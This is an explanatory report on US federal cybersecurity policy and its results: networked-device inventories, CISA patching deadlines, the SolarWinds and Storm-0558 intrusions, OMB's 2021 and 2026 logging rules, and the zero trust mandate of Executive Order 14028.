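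Agencies have done no better with networked devices. Congress passed a law on the security of such devices in 2020, and in December 2023 OMB ordered agencies to have an inventory of them by September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) gives the position two years after that deadline, at 22 large civilian agencies:

| Requirement | Agencies that had met it by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Establish an inventory | 15 |
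| Keep it up to date | 11 |
| Record all the required details of each device | 10 |
| All three | 7 |

The required details include a description of each device and its software version. Without the version, an agency cannot tell from its inventory which devices have a newly reported flaw. Seven agencies had no inventory.

Agencies blamed technical difficulties, lack of resources and competing priorities. OMB also deserves some blame. It updated its requirements in January 2025 but had not issued guidance for fiscal 2026 by the last day of that fiscal year, when GAO published its findings, so agencies had no current deadline. GAO recommended that OMB issue the guidance and check that agencies follow it. OMB did not comment.

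### Patching deadlines from 2015 to 2026

Once an agency finds a flaw, it has to fix it, usually by installing a patch from the software's maker. DHS set the first government-wide deadline in 2015, giving agencies 30 days to patch critical flaws in systems reachable from the internet, according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Orders Agencies Patch Critical Flaws Within 15 Days*.

In 2019, CISA's *BOD 19-02* halved the deadline for fixing critical flaws in internet-facing systems to 15 calendar days. Agencies had 30 days to fix high-severity flaws. Both deadlines ran from when CISA's scanners first detected the flaw from outside the agency's network. If an agency missed a deadline, CISA sent it a partly completed form listing the overdue flaws. The agency then had three working days to explain the delay, what it was doing in the meantime, and when it would finish.

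This approach did not cover computers inside the network, and it ranked flaws by severity regardless of whether anyone was exploiting them. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, issued in November 2021, reported that attackers had exploited fewer than 4 percent of all publicly known flaws. Some of these had only medium or low severity scores, but attackers can chain flaws, using a minor one to get a foothold and a second to gain more control.

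The 2021 directive therefore created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA adds a flaw if it meets three conditions:

- It has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw.
- There is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in a real attack.
- There is a clear way to fix it, such as a patch.

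Agencies normally had two weeks to fix a flaw listed in the catalog, anywhere it appeared on their networks, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten these periods in an emergency, and it granted no waivers. An agency that could not apply the fix in time had to isolate the affected machine or remove it from the network.

A two-week deadline is slow compared with attackers. By CISA's figures, attackers had begun to use 42 percent of the exploited flaws on the day they became public, and half of them within two days. CISA lists a flaw only after it has evidence of an attack, so an agency could meet every deadline and still leave a flaw unpatched for two weeks while criminals or spies were exploiting it elsewhere.

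The directive was also less strict in practice than its lack of waivers suggests. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* noted that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

### Three days, two weeks or the next upgrade

On June 10, 2026, CISA combined the two sets of rules in a new directive, BOD 26-04. CISA (2026) warned in its announcement that attackers' use of artificial intelligence may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack. The directive requires agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws much faster and lets them leave the least dangerous ones unfixed for longer.

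An agency must now ask four questions about each flaw, which CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out:

- **Exposure:** Can outsiders reach the affected machine from the internet?
- **KEV status:** Is the flaw in the catalog?
- **Automation:** Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- **Impact:** Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

The answers give sixteen combinations. The table below condenses the full list in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, a cybersecurity center at Carnegie Mellon University. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken into the machine.

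| Exposed to the internet? | Attack automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if not in the catalog | Deadline if in the catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and check |
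| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and check |

"Next upgrade" means the next time the agency carries out a scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine, which could be years away.

Suppose researchers announce a flaw in the software on an agency's file-transfer server. The server faces the internet, and the flaw gives an attacker total control, but the attack takes manual work for each target and nobody has used it yet. The agency has 14 days to fix it. On the fifth day, CISA learns of a real attack and adds the flaw to the catalog. The agency now has to fix the flaw within three days and check the server for intruders.

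An agency can also get more time by reducing the risk, for example by taking a system off the internet, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains. If the agency disconnects the file-transfer server from the internet, its deadline in the table is 14 days again. The agency should still check for intruders, because one could have got in while the server was exposed. If someone then finds a way to automate the attack, the deadline drops back to three days, even if outsiders can't reach the server.

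The check has to start quickly because patching can destroy evidence. Traces of an intruder may exist only in the computer's memory, which is lost when the machine shuts down. CISA's guidance, as Inside Privacy summarizes it, recommends a timetable that runs from the moment a flaw enters the catalog:

1. Within two hours, work out whether the flaw calls for a check and, if so, call in the response team.
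2. Within a day, save the contents of memory and other evidence, then apply the patch and begin to contain the affected systems.
3. During the second day, analyze the evidence for signs of unauthorized access or stolen data.
4. By the end of the third day, write up the findings and decide what to do next.

CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions for every flaw with a CVE number. Each agency must answer the remaining question, exposure, itself, so it has to know that a machine exists and how it connects to the internet. The directive therefore requires agencies to identify and tag every exposed machine and to confirm their lists of internet addresses each quarter. An agency with a poor inventory may wrongly believe that a server is internal and wait until the next upgrade to fix a flaw that needs fixing in 14 days.

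### Objections to the new deadlines

The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also objected that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch.

The objection about unlisted flaws is only partly right, because an agency has three days to fix the worst ones, whether or not CISA has added them to its catalog. These are exposed, automatable flaws that give an attacker total control. Flaws that have no patch are a harder problem. An agency can disconnect a machine it can't patch, but not if the machine runs something the public needs every day.

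The lenient half of the table carries a further risk. An unlisted flaw on an internal machine can wait for the next upgrade even if it gives an attacker total control, provided that the attack is hard to automate. An intruder who already has a foothold could use such a flaw as the second step of an attack. CISA would presumably list the flaw once it learned of an attack, which would cut the deadline to 14 days, but that would be too late for the first victim. The lenient deadlines still seem sensible for agencies that cannot patch everything, as long as they use the time saved to fix the urgent flaws.

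Agencies had until August 7, 2026, to update their patching policies and have until December 7 to start meeting the new deadlines, according to FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use. There seem to be no public figures on how many agencies were ready in early December.

FedRAMP had planned to make similar rules mandatory for cloud companies in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. It moved the date up to December 7, 2026, because the monthly scans that most approved services relied on were no longer good enough. Companies that are not ready can keep their approval until March 7, 2027, if they follow a corrective plan, so some cloud systems that agencies use may miss the December date.

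### How fast agencies have patched

The best public results concern the 2021 directive. In 2023 CISA official Goldstein said that civilian agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of flaws in the catalog in two years, including 7 million that year, The Record reported. The share of these flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent. The exposure of agencies' internet-facing systems to flaws in the catalog fell by 79 percent between fiscal 2022 and 2023, even though the catalog was growing. It had passed 1,000 entries by then, according to SecurityWeek.

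These figures are good evidence that agencies sped up, and the drop in internet-facing flaws matters most, because outsiders can attack those directly. But the figures don't show how often agencies met the normal two-week deadline, because the 45-day cutoff for slow repairs is more than three times as long. A 72 percent fall in the share of slow repairs could mean a drop from 50 percent to 14, or from 5 percent to 1.4. The 12 million figure counts every affected machine separately, so one flaw on 10,000 laptops adds 10,000, and CISA did not say how many instances remained.

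CISA was also still building the system that produces such numbers. In June 2023, 55 percent of agencies met its requirement to report on the catalog automatically through CDM, above the goal of 50 percent, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Beating Targets for Agency Automated CDM Reporting*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is the best case for a closer look at how agencies handle security flaws. A 2022 law required the department to hire an independent assessor. VA chose MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, which tested five of the department's most important systems and delivered its results between September 2023 and February 2024. MITRE reported 442 findings and rated 29 of them high-risk.

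By July 2025, VA said it had fixed 379 of the 442 flaws, including 27 of the 29 high-risk ones, GAO reported. VA had fixed all 107 findings in one system but only 33 of 65 in another, and did not expect to fix the rest of those until January 2028.

VA's policy gives staff 60 days to fix a high-risk flaw. The last two such flaws had been open for 17 to 21 months, at least eight times that limit. GAO did not identify them, so it is unclear whether they were in the KEV catalog or how easily an attacker could have reached them.

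VA's record-keeping was poor too. If staff cannot fix a flaw on time, the policy requires a written plan with an expected completion date. In March 2025, seven high- or moderate-risk flaws had neither a fix nor a plan, more than a year after MITRE reported them. Another high-risk flaw had a plan, but its completion date had passed 15 months earlier and nobody had updated the plan. By July, VA had either fixed each of the seven or written a plan for it.

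Officials blamed the late repairs on shortages of money and staff and a system migration, among other things. They blamed the paperwork problems on a reorganization after staff cuts. VA had already been warned about these problems. At a congressional hearing in 2024, its head of technology played down MITRE's findings by saying that the inspector general had already reported many of them. In at least two annual audits, the inspector general had also recommended that VA keep its repair plans current and put other protections in place when it could not fix a flaw on time, but VA had done neither by July 2025.

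## The SolarWinds compromise and the rules on logging

Patching doesn't protect an agency if someone has tampered with the update. In 2020, intruders working for the Russian government hid malicious software in an update from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose products many organizations use to manage their networks. They got into at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies before a security firm exposed them. OMB responded in 2021 with a rule on the logs that agencies must keep. Most large agencies missed the final deadline in 2023, and OMB replaced the rule in May 2026.

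### How the tampered update worked

Software makers put a digital signature on their updates. A customer's computer checks the signature to confirm that the update came from the maker and that nobody has changed it since. The check is useless if an intruder changes the software inside the maker's own network, before the maker signs it. In outline, the attack had four steps:

1. The intruders broke into SolarWinds and added hidden code to an update for Orion, its network management software.
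2. SolarWinds signed and published the update as usual, and customers installed it.
3. The hidden code contacted a server that the intruders controlled and identified the network it had landed in.
4. The intruders picked the networks that interested them and broke further into those.

MeriTalk quoted Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the investigation, as saying that about 18,000 organizations downloaded the update. The intruders therefore pursued at most about 0.6 percent of the networks open to them. Their restraint probably helped them stay hidden, since every further step inside a network could expose them. *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reported that they had complete access to files and email in the networks they chose. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also lists the US court system and several state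 and local agencies among the victims.

FireEye, a cybersecurity company, exposed the campaign in December 2020 after finding that the SolarWinds update had let the intruders into its own systems. The Council on Foreign Relations gives February 2020, ten months earlier, as the likely start, though some analysts trace the campaign to October 2019. GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) dates the attacks on SolarWinds itself to September 2019.

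### What EINSTEIN was built to catch

The government already had a sensor system, EINSTEIN, that monitored traffic in and out of civilian agencies' networks. According to GAO, it detects and blocks attacks on participating agencies and lets CISA use what it learns from an attack on one agency to protect the others. CISA officials reported in May 2022 that EINSTEIN had proved effective against known threats.

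EINSTEIN probably missed the SolarWinds update mainly because it looked for signs of earlier attacks, such as the addresses of servers that criminals had used before, and this attack shared none of them. The update came from a supplier that agencies trusted, and its hidden code contacted a server that nobody had yet reported as malicious. Defenders could search for signs of the attack once FireEye had published them, but by then the intruders had already had months to work.

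Network sensors can also miss an intruder who reads an employee's email stored in a cloud company's data center, because the intruder doesn't have to touch the agency's own network. CISA was modernizing EINSTEIN partly because agencies were moving to the cloud.

Even for known threats, the system depends on agencies learning about them in time. In GAO's 2023 audit, 14 of 24 agencies said secrecy rules made it hard to collect or share information about threats. One official described the difficulty of taking a sign of an attack from a classified network and using it on an unclassified one. Thirteen agencies said the information they received was late or of poor quality.

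### The government's response

In January 2022, GAO reviewed the federal responses to SolarWinds and to a separate attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers. Officials told GAO that information from industry had helped them quickly work out how far the SolarWinds campaign had spread, according to SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange*. ExecutiveGov reported that a coordination group gave agencies and companies one place to discuss the response. But GAO also found gaps in how the government shared information. In the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022), committee chair Carolyn Maloney complained of "significant gaps" in the government's ability to respond more than a year after SolarWinds was discovered.

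Of the 24 large agencies GAO reviewed, 19 did not report SolarWinds as a "major incident", the label that obliges an agency to notify Congress. Two of the 19 said they had found no compromised systems or data, but 16 gave GAO no further explanation. Many of the 19 may have been right not to report it, since the intruders are known to have breached only nine agencies. But if all nine were among the 24, at least four of them did not report the breach as a major incident.

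Of the 23 large civilian agencies, 18 wrote reports on the lessons of the SolarWinds compromise, and 14 of those concluded that they needed to change their policies in areas such as incident response, logging and patching. The other five agencies wrote no report, either because they had never run an affected version of Orion or because they decided they did not need one.

### What the breach shows about agencies

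The break-in is poor evidence that agencies were worse defended than companies. FireEye, whose business is catching intruders, installed the same update. Neuberger said many of the other victims were technology companies, in remarks quoted in Packet Storm's *SolarWinds attack hit 100 companies and took months of planning*. Victim counts don't settle the question either, because the intruders chose their targets, and spies who can enter 18,000 networks will naturally pick government departments regardless of how well those departments are defended.

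The case offers more evidence about detection. FireEye noticed an intruder and traced the intrusion to the update. Neuberger admitted that agencies had trouble seeing what was happening on their own systems. "Even within federal networks, culture, and authorities inhibit visibility," she said, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But FireEye was one of about 100 compromised companies, and the others had not raised a public alarm either. Its success shows that a very capable defender could find these intruders, but not that companies in general were better at it than agencies.

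### The 2021 logging rule

A log entry might record which account opened a file, when, and from what address. Defenders can monitor entries as they arrive or search old ones after a break-in, though OPM's logs were too poor for investigators to reconstruct its breach fully.

Executive Order 14028, the wider response to SolarWinds, told OMB to write rules on logging. Young (2021), in *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, did so in August 2021, in the memorandum known as M-21-31. She was then OMB's acting director. The memorandum sorted logs by how useful they are for detecting threats and gave agencies two years to climb three tiers:

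| Tier | Logs the agency keeps | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Some of the most useful logs are missing | None |
| 1, basic | All of the most useful logs | August 2022 |
| 2, intermediate | Those of intermediate value as well | February 2023 |
| 3, advanced | Every required log | August 2023 |

Agencies had to keep nearly all of these logs for 12 months in active storage, where staff can search them easily, and then for 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower. They had to keep full recordings of network traffic for only 72 hours. CISA and the FBI could ask for the logs, sometimes almost as soon as agencies created them. By tier 3, agencies also needed software to spot unusual user behavior, such as an administrator's account doing things its owner never does.

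Even the "basic" tier required many kinds of logs, which fill about fifteen pages of the technical appendix. They cover logins, administrators' actions, internet address lookups, and activity on Windows, Apple and Linux computers and on Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services. Every part of an agency had to comply, so one bureau that fell short could keep a whole department at tier 0.

### Three agencies out of 23

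GAO checked the 23 large civilian agencies in August 2023, when all of them should have reached tier 3. Only the Agriculture Department, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration had. Three more were at tier 1, and the other 17 were still at tier 0.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes this look somewhat worse than it was. One official said his agency had met 98 percent of the tier 1 requirements and still scored zero. But the agencies' forecasts suggest that most were not so close. Seven expected to reach tier 3 between fiscal 2024 and 2026, and ten gave GAO no updated date.

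Agencies gave several reasons:

- **Money:** Seventeen cited funding or limited resources. Officials said that two years was too short a time to secure money for the staff, software and licenses. One agency thought it would need more than nine years unless it got extra funding for contractors.
- **Storage:** Seventeen needed more of it. One agency was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and estimated that full compliance would take 70. (A terabyte is about a trillion bytes.)
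- **Technology:** Twelve had gaps in their technology or complicated systems, including old ones.
- **Staff:** Eight did not have enough people for the work. One expected to need a team three times as large.

The second agency on that list would generate about 25,000 terabytes a year at 70 terabytes a day, although it could delete any full traffic recordings after three days. The agencies that succeeded had mostly started early. Agriculture had already been merging its security operations centers under a 2018 OMB order, and the Small Business Administration had been simplifying its security services. The National Science Foundation attributed its success to better licenses and close work with its software supplier.

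The results also cast doubt on the inspectors general's ratings of incident response. Nine of the 17 agencies at tier 0 had received a level 4 or 5 rating in fiscal 2022, and the Justice Department had received the top rating. Even a capable response team with good plans will struggle to reconstruct an intrusion without complete logs.

GAO recommended that 19 agencies carry out the logging rule in full. In May 2026, nearly three years after the rule's deadline, GAO listed all 19 recommendations as open because none of the agencies had given it enough evidence to close them.

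### How the State Department caught an intruder

One of the agencies at tier 0 had used its logs to uncover a major espionage campaign two months before the deadline. In May and June 2023, a group with ties to China that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was a federal panel of officials and private experts, gives the fullest account.

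After a user logs in, Microsoft's system issues a token that the mail service accepts as proof of identity. Microsoft signs its tokens with a secret key. The intruders had somehow obtained a signing key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens, so they did not need anyone's password or smart card. That key should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for government and business accounts too.

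The State Department paid for a premium Microsoft license that included a log of every time a person or application opened mail. Its security staff had spent three years dealing with suspicious access to mailboxes. They used the log to list the applications that normally opened State's mail and wrote a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when something unusual opened it.

State Department staff noticed odd activity on June 15, and the rule set off several alerts the next day. The rule had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have been innocent too, but staff investigated and called Microsoft that day. The department later told the FBI that the intruders had been in its mailboxes since June 13, so it apparently caught them within about two days. The intruders still took about 60,000 emails from the department and got into six more accounts between June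 21 and 24, during the investigation.

The Commerce Department had not bought the premium license. It learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on June 23, a week after State's call. Microsoft first told Commerce that the intruders had taken data on June 21, but logs it supplied later showed that they had been there since June 6. Microsoft switched on the better logging for Commerce, but this recorded only new activity. For earlier activity, Commerce had to rely on incomplete records from Microsoft.

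Commerce should probably have had the log that State used. Young's memorandum put Microsoft's audit logs "w/ Advanced Audit Features" in tier 1, due in August 2022, and those features seem to include that log. Commerce was still at tier 0 a year after the deadline.

But State was at tier 0 too. The tiers were a poor guide to which department could catch an intruder, because they measured how completely an agency kept its logs, and State caught one by using a single log well. The board heard that few organizations analyzed this log in detail and that smaller ones would find it hard to do so.

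### Microsoft's failures

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and it blamed Microsoft. The company had meant to retire the stolen key in March 2021, but it was still replacing keys for its consumer service by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a large outage. It had no automatic replacement and no alert to warn staff when a key was too old.

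Other cloud companies had better protections. Google relied as much as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them. A forged token has no matching record, so the system can reject it. Oracle gave each customer its own keys, which limits how much an intruder can reach with one key.

Microsoft also lacked the logs to determine how or when the intruders got the key, and it still did not know by the time the board finished its review. In September 2023 the company had published a statement that the key had probably leaked in a file created by a system crash. It realized soon afterwards that it had found no such file containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

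The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It also mentioned a second breach that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, in which Russia's foreign intelligence service got into Microsoft staff email and some of the company's source code. Microsoft replied that it would keep strengthening its systems and improving its sensors and logs, Fortune (2024) reported.

Microsoft also bears some of the blame for Commerce's missing records, because it charged extra for them. The board recommended that cloud companies provide security logs at no additional cost and keep them for at least six months, and noted that Microsoft had recently stopped charging extra for detailed logging. These changes matter to agencies because they can log cloud activity only as far as the provider allows.

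### The 2026 replacement

OMB withdrew the 2021 rule on May 22, 2026. OMB director Vought (2026) set out the new rule, M-26-14, in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. Agencies must now organize their logging around two purposes, watching for intruders in real time and investigating after a suspected break-in. Like the old rule, the new one does not cover national security systems. It also leaves out certain Defense Department and intelligence systems (Security Boulevard, *Knowing What You Know*, 2026).

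| | 2021 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to search | 12 months | 6 months |
| Total retention | 30 months | 12 months |
| Scoring | One score for the whole agency | Share of systems at each level |
| Final deadline | August 2023 | 320 days after CISA publishes a technical guide |

The new levels depend partly on results. Every agency must reach level 3 by the final deadline. At that level, a system's logs must produce useful alerts for at least 70 percent of the activities on OMB's minimum list, such as changes to users' privileges. The system's owners must also list 90 percent of its devices and software in a central inventory and collect logs from 90 percent of those listed. A system can therefore pass with logs from only 81 percent of its devices and software, and the real share could be lower because many agencies have unreliable inventories.

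The memorandum also seems to contradict itself. Its list of minimum requirements requires logs to be searchable for six months, but level 3 requires only three months. The six-month requirement appears only at level 4, which has no deadline. An agency could therefore reach the required level on time and still fall short of the stated minimum.

### Too much data, or a missed target?

Vought wrote that the 2021 rule had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" was neither practical nor cost-effective for most of them. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) likewise presented the change as a move to a more risk-based approach. A less charitable explanation is that OMB dropped the target because agencies had missed it.

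There is good evidence that the old rule required too much. A tenfold increase in one agency's logs is a huge burden, and much of that data would have gone unread. The State Department's success also supports the new emphasis on alerts. Scoring each system separately makes sense too, because otherwise an agency that is 98 percent of the way to a tier would get the same zero as one that has barely started.

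But the claim that agencies couldn't use the data is only a partial explanation. Three agencies, including the large Department of Agriculture, met the whole rule. The log that exposed Storm-0558 was apparently in the rule's first tier, so at least some of the data that agencies failed to collect was very useful. Vought's memorandum gives no figures showing which logs had gone unused or what they had cost.

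The cut in total retention is the hardest part to justify. OMB cut the time that logs must stay easy to search from 12 months to six. It cut the slower storage that follows from 18 months to six, although that is the cheaper kind. Old logs matter most when an intruder has been inside for a long time, as in two of the government's worst breaches:

| Intrusion | First known access to discovery | Would 30 months of logs reach back to the start? | Would 12 months? |
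|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, first intruder | July 2012 to March 2014 (20 months) | Yes | No |
| OPM, second intruder | May 2014 to April 2015 (11 months) | Yes | Barely |
| SolarWinds | February 2020, or perhaps October 2019, to December 2020 (10 to 14 months) | Yes | Only if the later date is right |
| Microsoft's cloud | May to June 2023 (about 1 month) | Yes | Yes |

Investigators never established how the first intruder got into OPM. Under the 2026 minimum, an agency in the same position could already have deleted the records of the break-in and of the eight months that followed. The review board, by contrast, had advised cloud companies to keep logs of access to their signing keys for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. Agencies may still keep logs for longer than 12 months, and CISA's guide is supposed to recommend when they should, but an agency short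 of money has little reason to do more than the minimum.

The way OMB made the change also supports the less charitable explanation. OMB withdrew the whole rule at once, when it could have kept tier 1 in force until the new levels took effect, and it tied every new deadline to a guide that CISA had yet to write. GAO will now judge its 19 open recommendations against the new memorandum, so no agency has to account for failing to meet the old one.

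OMB's new rule still requires logging. It explicitly covers networked devices such as sensors and building controls, which agencies have struggled even to count, and its timetable is tighter than the old one's. CISA had until August 20, 2026, to publish its guide. If it did so on that day, agencies must reach level 1 by December 18, 2026, and level 3 by July 6, 2027.

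## The zero trust mandate of Executive Order 14028

Zero trust, the most ambitious of the five practices, is meant to limit what an intruder already inside an agency's network can reach. In May 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to adopt it, and OMB gave them until September 30, 2024, to meet a first set of goals. A few weeks before the deadline, the federal chief information officer said the largest agencies were almost finished. In November 2026, GAO reported that only 5 of 22 large agencies had addressed all the zero trust guidance it checked. The two assessments measured different things, so they conflict less than they appear to.

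### A guarded perimeter or a check on every request

In the traditional design, an agency guards the edge of its network, or perimeter. Firewalls block outsiders, and employees log in once to get inside. People who work from home use a virtual private network, an encrypted connection that in effect puts their laptop inside the perimeter. From there they can often connect to systems they don't need, and so can an intruder who has stolen a login or infected a single computer. The second OPM intruder used one contractor's credentials to break in and then stole OPM's background files and personnel records from a data center at another department.

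Under zero trust, being inside the network earns a user nothing. Suppose a claims examiner at a benefits agency wants to open an applicant's medical record. In the design that OMB has asked agencies to build, the request goes through five kinds of check:

1. **Identity:** The examiner logs in to the claims application itself, using a PIV card or security key. A central identity system confirms that the examiner still works at the agency and in what job.
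2. **Device:** The system checks that the agency knows the laptop and that its patches are up to date.
3. **Network:** The connection is encrypted, even inside the agency's own building, and leads only to the claims application. The laptop has no path to the payroll system.
4. **Application:** The application decides whether someone in this job may open this particular record.
5. **Data:** A label marks the record as sensitive, and the system logs the access. If the examiner's account suddenly asks for thousands of such records, the system can raise an alarm or block the requests.

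The agency keeps checking after the login. If something looks wrong, it can make the examiner log in again, restrict what the account can do, or cut off its access.

An intruder who has only the examiner's password fails the first check. One who has infected the laptop is harder to stop, because malware can work through a session the examiner has already opened, but that intruder can reach only what the examiner can.

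The name "zero trust" is an exaggeration, since an agency still has to trust the system that verifies its users' identities. In 2023 the Storm-0558 group forged tokens that Microsoft's mail service accepted as proof of identity, and checking those tokens at the agency's end would not have helped. OMB's design also relies heavily on cloud companies. For example, it encourages agencies to let a cloud provider manage their encryption keys. This is a good defense against an intruder who controls an agency's own application, because a separate system still records every attempt to decrypt data, but it is a poor defense if the intruder is in the cloud company's systems.

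### What Biden and OMB ordered

Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on May 12, 2021, five months after FireEye exposed the SolarWinds compromise. "Incremental improvements will not give us the security we need," he wrote. The order gave agencies 60 days to plan their move to zero trust, according to GovWin's *OMB Puts Federal Agencies on the Path to Zero Trust Cybersecurity* (2022). It also required them to encrypt their data and formally join the CDM program, and it led to the 2021 logging rule. Following the order, OMB required agencies to collect written assurances of secure development from software makers.

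Memorandum M-22-09, *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022), set out the specific zero trust goals in January 2022. It grouped them under five headings from a model developed by CISA. The table lists the main goals, which agencies had to meet by the end of September 2024.

| Heading | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| Identity | Run a central identity system for staff; require phishing-resistant login for each application; check at least one fact about the device before granting access |
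| Devices | Build a reliable inventory through CDM; deploy endpoint detection software widely |
| Networks | Encrypt web traffic and internet address lookups inside the agency; plan how to isolate systems from one another |
| Applications | Test applications thoroughly, with help from outside firms; welcome reports of flaws from the public; open one internal system to the internet |
| Data | Start to label sensitive documents and control access to them automatically; audit access to encrypted data in the cloud; keep the logs that the 2021 rule required |

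The 2015 cyber sprint left many applications still accepting passwords, even after agencies began requiring cards for network login. The identity goals addressed this weakness. Young told agencies to enforce strong authentication at the application and eventually to stop relying on network login. She also gave them a year to drop rules that make people change their passwords regularly or include special characters, because such rules lead people to choose weaker passwords.

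OMB's zero trust memorandum required each agency to choose at least one system of moderate sensitivity that only insiders could reach and, within a year, make it fully usable over the internet without a virtual private network. An agency cannot rely on its perimeter to protect a system that anyone on the internet can try to log in to. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), the web version of the memorandum, explains that OMB wanted agencies to discover the obstacles early.

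When agencies encrypt internal traffic, security staff can no longer read it for signs of an intruder unless they decrypt it. A device that can decrypt everything is an attractive target for attackers. OMB left agencies to balance these risks. It suggested that they inspect traffic closely around systems that hold sensitive data and have few, predictable users, and look for unusual patterns elsewhere without decrypting the traffic.

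The isolation requirement was the weakest. Separating systems from one another does the most to stop an intruder from moving between them, but agencies only had to write a plan for it and start carrying it out. An agency could therefore have met every goal on time while many of its machines could still connect freely to one another. OMB described its aim as "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity" and expected the full transition to take years.

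Agencies also had little time to get funding. OMB told them to pay for the work in fiscal 2022 and 2023 from their existing budgets or to apply to the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances IT upgrades across the government. They could request new money for fiscal 2024, but that fiscal year ended on the day of the deadline. In GovCIO Media's *Cyber Leaders Embrace New Draft Zero Trust Guidance*, an official at the National Archives complained that "the budget cycle and the executive order did not align" and that agencies like hers lacked the resources to carry out the order.

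### What later orders kept and changed

President Biden's zero trust mandate has remained in effect since he left office. On January 15, 2025, five days before his term ended, OMB told agencies to keep raising their zero trust maturity. Biden signed a second cybersecurity order that week, and President Trump amended it with an order of his own in June 2025, dropping some of its rules for software makers. Neither order revoked Executive Order 14028.

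In April 2025, three months into Trump's second term, OMB and CIGIE still tied the core metrics for inspectors general to Biden's order and the 2022 memorandum. CISA has also kept publishing advice. In June 2026, *CISA Issues Zero Trust Guide Supporting TIC 3.0 Adoption* (Jamison, 2026) reported on a new guide in the agency's "Journey to Zero Trust" series.

The clearest change is to logging, where OMB replaced the 2021 rule in May 2026. Trump's cybersecurity orders the following month mostly concerned other matters. One deals with AI, including the secure deployment of frontier models (Edwards, 2026, *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models*). The other is a policy for national security systems (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*).

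### The scores announced in 2024

Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, gave the best-known progress figures at a conference in September 2024. According to MeriTalk, she said that the 24 largest agencies were all "in the high 90 percent range" and that completion across all agencies had risen from 81 to 87 percent. She did not define what they were completing. FedScoop's *Federal CIO says agencies are nearing completion of zero-trust implementation* took her to mean the basic elements of zero trust. OMB did not reply to FedScoop's request for comment before publication.

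If the largest agencies were in the high 90s and the overall figure was 87 percent, the smaller agencies must have been well behind. About 100 agencies had to send OMB updated plans that fall, and if all of them counted equally, the smaller ones averaged roughly 84 percent. Yet inspectors general have rated small agencies' security programs effective much more often than large ones'. Perhaps large agencies can afford to buy and install more tools but find it harder to make them work everywhere.

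Other figures from the same period suggest that the score gave agencies substantial partial credit. In CyberScoop's *Agencies face ‘inflection point’ ahead of looming zero-trust deadline, CISA official says* (2024), Shelly Hartsook, a senior CISA official, reported that agencies' use of multifactor authentication had risen from 53 to 80 percent since late fiscal 2021, and their use of phishing-resistant methods from 46 to 71 percent. These gains were large but fell short of OMB's requirement that all staff use phishing-resistant login.

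The record on logging is even harder to reconcile with the score. The memorandum has about fifteen main requirements for agencies, so an agency that missed one entirely would score about 93 percent on a simple count. One requirement was to keep the logs specified in the 2021 rule, and in May 2026 GAO was still waiting for most large agencies to show that they had done so. The score therefore either left out logging or counted partly finished work.

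The 2022 goal was for agencies to have a complete inventory of their devices, but most large agencies still had problems with their hardware inventories in 2025. GAO nevertheless judged that the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) program had generally met OMB's expectations for supporting zero trust. That judgment concerned the program's help to agencies, not the state of their inventories.

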